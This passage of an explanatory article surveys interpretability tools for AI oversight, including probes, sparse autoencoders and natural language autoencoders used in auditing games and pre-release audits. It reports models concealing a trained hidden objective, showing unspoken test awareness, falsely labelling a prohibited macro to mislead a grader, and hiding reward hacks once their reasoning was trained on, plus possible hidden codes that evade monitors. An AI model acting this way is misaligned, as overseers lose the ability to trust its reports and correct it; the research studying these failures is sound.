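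The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier with few latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns. The result is partly explained by the dictionary losing relevant information. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of request, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, so a reconstruction can look adequate for a task until the inputs change. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not isolate it. They report that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latents did.

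The dictionary did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could use punctuation to tell the sets apart. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's near-perfect score partly depends on what the dictionary revealed.

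Their team nevertheless gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A linear probe takes little compute and performed better on this task. It doesn't make the model easier to understand, but an overseer who only needs to catch harmful requests may not need that understanding.

### Changing what a model does

Overseers also want to correct problems after finding them. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either. But oversight often requires preventing something that a user is asking for, and a prompt is a weaker safeguard in that case because the user can try to override it.

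Farrell and colleagues tested using latents to suppress a model's knowledge of bioweapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than existing methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a success by Karvonen and colleagues, who had few labelled examples and found that removing latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues think such successes are mostly limited to niche settings with simple concepts that a dictionary probably captures easily.

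In another favourable case, Marks and colleagues (2024) used latents to find and remove a gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Deleting gendered words from the biographies, which doesn't require a dictionary, also worked well.

### Finding a problem that nobody has defined

All these comparisons started with a known target. In *Position*, a 2026 paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the poor results. They think sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a problem they haven't thought of, but they can look through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for one.

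The question-mark latent supports this argument, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler tools can make similar discoveries. They used one dataset to test whether text written by a person could be distinguished from text written by ChatGPT. A latent that mostly responds to punctuation did this surprisingly well, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

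Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent and a linear probe both flagged sentences that the dataset wrongly labelled grammatical. With corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate overall, but the latent did much better on the mislabelled sentences. It had less capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes, which could be an advantage for an overseer with unreliable labels.

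When developers train a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, the model can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared a dictionary's latents before and after such training and found several associated with misaligned "personas". A latent for toxic characters controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly, and its activity helped predict whether a model would behave this way.

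The dictionary let the researchers find a plausible cause without guessing it beforehand. But the study did not compare investigators with and without a dictionary. In smaller open models, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction with a similar effect without a dictionary, by subtracting the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. This method works only after someone has noticed the misaligned answers, and the direction it yields has no label. The OpenAI researchers also repaired their model without using a latent, by training it further on a few hundred good examples.

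### An auditing game with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether researchers could find a problem deliberately hidden in a model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Teams of researchers who knew none of this then had to work out what was wrong with the model.

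Three of the four teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But those three teams could also inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could inspect neither, so the result doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. Searching the training data by meaning was also a strong baseline, because a query like "reward model bias" leads directly to the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder can lead someone to the same documents through the latents they activate, but this is a more complicated way to do the same search.

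This matters for real audits because the cause of a problem might be rare in the training data or might not be in any particular document. An auditor would then need to find it in the model itself.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders are meant to make that possible without a dictionary. Anthropic trains them using two modified copies of the model under study, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

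1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation from one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the model. The original model doesn't change during training.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of an ordinary token's vector and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation.
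4. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. It also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation.

The model's code stays as graded and distributed as before, and only the explanation is discrete, because it consists of words. Unlike a dictionary, the explanation isn't limited to a fixed list of items, so an ordinary sentence can express a relation between two ideas or a degree of certainty.

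The reconstruction objective does not require the text to make sense, and in early experiments some explanations became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To keep the explanations readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of the texts that produced the activations, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. During later training, they also penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from its starting point.

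The researchers measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The initial training on summaries reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance is still missing. A high figure wouldn't prove that the explanations are correct anyway, as Korznikov and colleagues showed for sparse dictionaries.

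### Hidden codes and false claims

The two copies might also communicate through a private code. For example, the verbaliser could use the order of its sentences to encode a number without any reader noticing. Binary codes already give some reason to suspect this, since they may move information elsewhere instead of removing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering the explanations and measuring how much worse reconstruction became. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training. These changes would have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording or order. Shortening the explanations to a few sentences, or removing contradictory claims, had a larger effect but also removed ordinary information. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden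 code, though they expect that enough further training could produce one.

The researchers also used edited explanations to change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it was preparing the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and changed related words too. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation. When this change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

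The result of a second edit is harder to explain as the model repeating an inserted word. The researchers prompted the model for an odd number but specified a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

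Many specific claims in the explanations are false. For example, the explanations for the rabbit couplet quote the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more often correct than statements about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference wasn't reliable enough to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

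The verbaliser's explanations are easier to read than a list of latents, but their faithfulness is harder to establish. A reader can check a supposed quotation against the prompt, but can't check a statement about the model's unspoken reasoning in the same way. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may infer something from an activation that the original model never represented. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do this.

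### Unspoken signs of test awareness

Developers want to know whether a model treats a safety test as a test, because it might behave differently in real use. Sometimes a model's written answer or reasoning mentions that a situation looks artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs of test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't write down. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if at least one explanation referred to an evaluation.

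This rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no response openly mentioned being in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) highlights rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary use of the Claude website and 4% (two of 50) in the company's own coding sessions. Both of those coding sessions were in fact about designing evaluations.

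Nobody can observe directly whether the model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. Adding a direction associated with evaluations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but its absolute value depends on arbitrary choices such as the number of tokens examined. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it in writing, because the 50 tokens examined usually didn't include the short passage where it did so.

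The study did not compare the method with simpler ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect test awareness, and that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work too. They note that a follow-up question gives the model a chance to notice new clues or answer dishonestly. A probe avoids both problems, so it would be the more informative comparison.

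### An automated audit

The researchers compared tools in an automated version of the auditing game. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated the version of Haiku with the hidden objective, using different combinations of conversation, training-data search, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. A run counted as successful only if the agent's report went beyond listing Haiku's odd habits and established that Haiku had knowledge of its own biases as a documented feature of reward models.

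Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12–15% of runs with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it contained chocolate, and found explanations that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate, whatever other tools the agents had. They helped agents find latents for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not a latent for reward-model bias in general.

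However, the researchers trained the dictionary only on generic text, without the invented Oxford documents, so it had little chance to learn a latent for such a rare idea. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the documents but failed with one trained on generic text. The new result therefore shows that a generic dictionary can miss the concept an auditor needs, but not that a sparse code is unable to represent it.

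The natural language autoencoder was also trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained what Haiku had learned from the documents. The verbaliser might have recognised an activation about chocolate and added the connection to reward models from its own weights, whether or not the activation contained it. Either way, the explanation helps an auditor who wants to know what is wrong with Haiku, because Haiku had learned the connection. But the explanation is faithful to the activation only if the activation contained that connection.

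The researchers also used some inside knowledge in setting up the agents' tools, since they placed both autoencoders at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders at a later layer revealed particular biases but no terms for that general idea. In a real audit, nobody would know beforehand which layer to examine.

Simple search was again a strong baseline where it was available. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often found them almost immediately. They did better than agents with access to all the training data, because the latter mostly searched data from the later stages of training. Natural language autoencoders helped the agents with access to all the training data but not those with only the pretraining data. The autoencoders also did not significantly increase the number of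 odd habits that agents discovered. They mainly helped agents link those habits to a common cause, though most runs without training data still failed to find that cause.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has used these explanations in safety audits of models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, a user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, the explanations referred to the eventual language well before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected that faulty training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

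In another case, the researchers rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Text explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers tested this hypothesis with a dictionary of sparse features and confirmed it. They traced the reported number more strongly to an earlier "ends in 91" feature than to an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output.

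During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros, which are reusable shortcuts in a program. The model used one anyway and added a label indicating that it had not. The explanations described the label as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's visible output contained no such reasoning.

These cases are good evidence that the explanations can direct auditors to real problems, and in the language case the auditors then found the faulty data. But nobody gave the same conversations to equally skilled auditors without the explanations, so the cases aren't controlled comparisons. A direct search for training examples with mismatched languages might also have found the language problem, once someone thought to look for them.

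Natural language autoencoders need a lot of compute, which limits how widely developers can use them. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need little enough compute that developers might use them to monitor a model continuously. An overseer could use a probe to flag suspicious passages and a natural language autoencoder to investigate a few of them.

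### When training acts on the readable evidence

In all these audits, the researchers trained tools to read a model without training the model to satisfy the tools. Evidence from the written reasoning that many language models produce before an answer suggests that training a model to satisfy such tools is risky. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that directly trained the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes used reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

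During training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although the behaviour had become worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

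Training can have a similar effect without targeting mentions of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training a model with a common penalty that keeps its outputs close to those of its earlier version. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Ordinary-looking reasoning is probably closer to what the earlier version would have written, so the penalty would favour it even if the behaviour changed.

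Training against activations could fail in the same way. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever a latent for deception was active. Training might make the model less deceptive, or it might move the same information to a direction that the latent doesn't detect. Both outcomes would reduce the penalty, so developers couldn't tell them apart by monitoring the latent.

The experiments that forced codes to be sparse or discrete restricted the form of every feature, whatever its meaning. They did not reward a model for concealing any particular feature. Training a sparse autoencoder on a finished model does not change the model.

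A model can take a simple shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but it can't take one without the activations that produce it. Researchers can't recover a sentence the model never wrote. If training moved the relevant information to other directions in the activations, though, they might recover that information by training a new probe on the changed model, provided they had independent examples of the shortcuts.
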